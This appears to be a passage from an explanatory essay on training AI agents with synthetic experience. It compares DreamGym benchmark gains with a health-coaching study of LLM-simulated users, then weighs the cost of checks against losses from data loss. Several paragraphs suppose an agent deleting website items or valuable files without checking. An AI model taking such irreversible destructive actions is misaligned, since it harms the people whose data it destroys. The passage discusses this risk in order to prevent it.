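Chen and colleagues report an improvement of over 40% with less than 10% of the external data. The saving in data applies to all three benchmarks, but only WebArena shows an improvement that large. The agent's success rate there was 9.7%, compared with a baseline of 6.1%, which is a relative gain of 59% but still means it failed about nine tasks in ten. Ordinary training had already worked badly on WebArena because it lacks a reliable way to reset. The gain was 15% on WebShop and 7% on ALFWorld, and it disappeared with some other models.

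The experiment shows that practice in DreamGym can replace most practice in the actual benchmark environments when the aim is to complete tasks. It shows nothing about real losses, because nobody can lose anything in those benchmarks either, and the reward counts only completed tasks. Practising in DreamGym would keep an agent from deleting items on a real website during training, but this reward wouldn't teach it to protect the items later.

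Albers, de Groot and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable result for synthetic experience in *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?*, a study of health coaching. They used data from four earlier studies of apps designed to help people stop smoking or cope with stress. They prompted five language models with a user's state, such as being confident of quitting but seeing little point in preparing for it. Each model then predicted how much effort the user would make after a certain message and what state the user would be in next.

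Estimates of these rewards and transitions were more accurate with 40 to 200 real samples per action than with any number of generated samples. Generating more than about 200 samples per action hardly helped, because the extra samples repeated the same errors. Although the estimates were less accurate, policies trained on generated samples still did better than the worst or random policies, and in one of the four studies the best model's policy almost matched the one learned from real data. Albers and colleagues therefore recommend using generated samples before any real data exist.

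They also asked people to make the same predictions, and the best language models did about as well as the people. This suggests that the difficulty comes more from the task than from the models, since a few facts about someone's motivation don't determine what that person will do. The models in the study had at most 70 billion parameters, and larger or newer ones might still do somewhat better.

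The two experiments differ mainly in what the language model had to imitate. A website follows rules that a model can infer from examples, but a smoker's response to a message depends on many things the description leaves out. Cursor's engineers found the same difference between imitating a computer and imitating its user. This is a serious limitation for training on real costs, because the harm done when software deletes a file depends on what the file was worth to people.

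Even 200 real samples are too few when losses are rare. If one unchecked deletion in 1,000 destroys valuable data, a sample of 200 has only an 18% chance of including a loss. A coding agent can collect this evidence without destroying anything, because a check also reveals whether the directory holds valuable data. At a 1% risk, 200 checks cost $1,000, whereas 200 unchecked deletions cost $6,000 on average. When the risk is below 1 in 600, checking costs more on average than the losses it prevents, but the deployer can budget $5 per check, and the owners keep their data.
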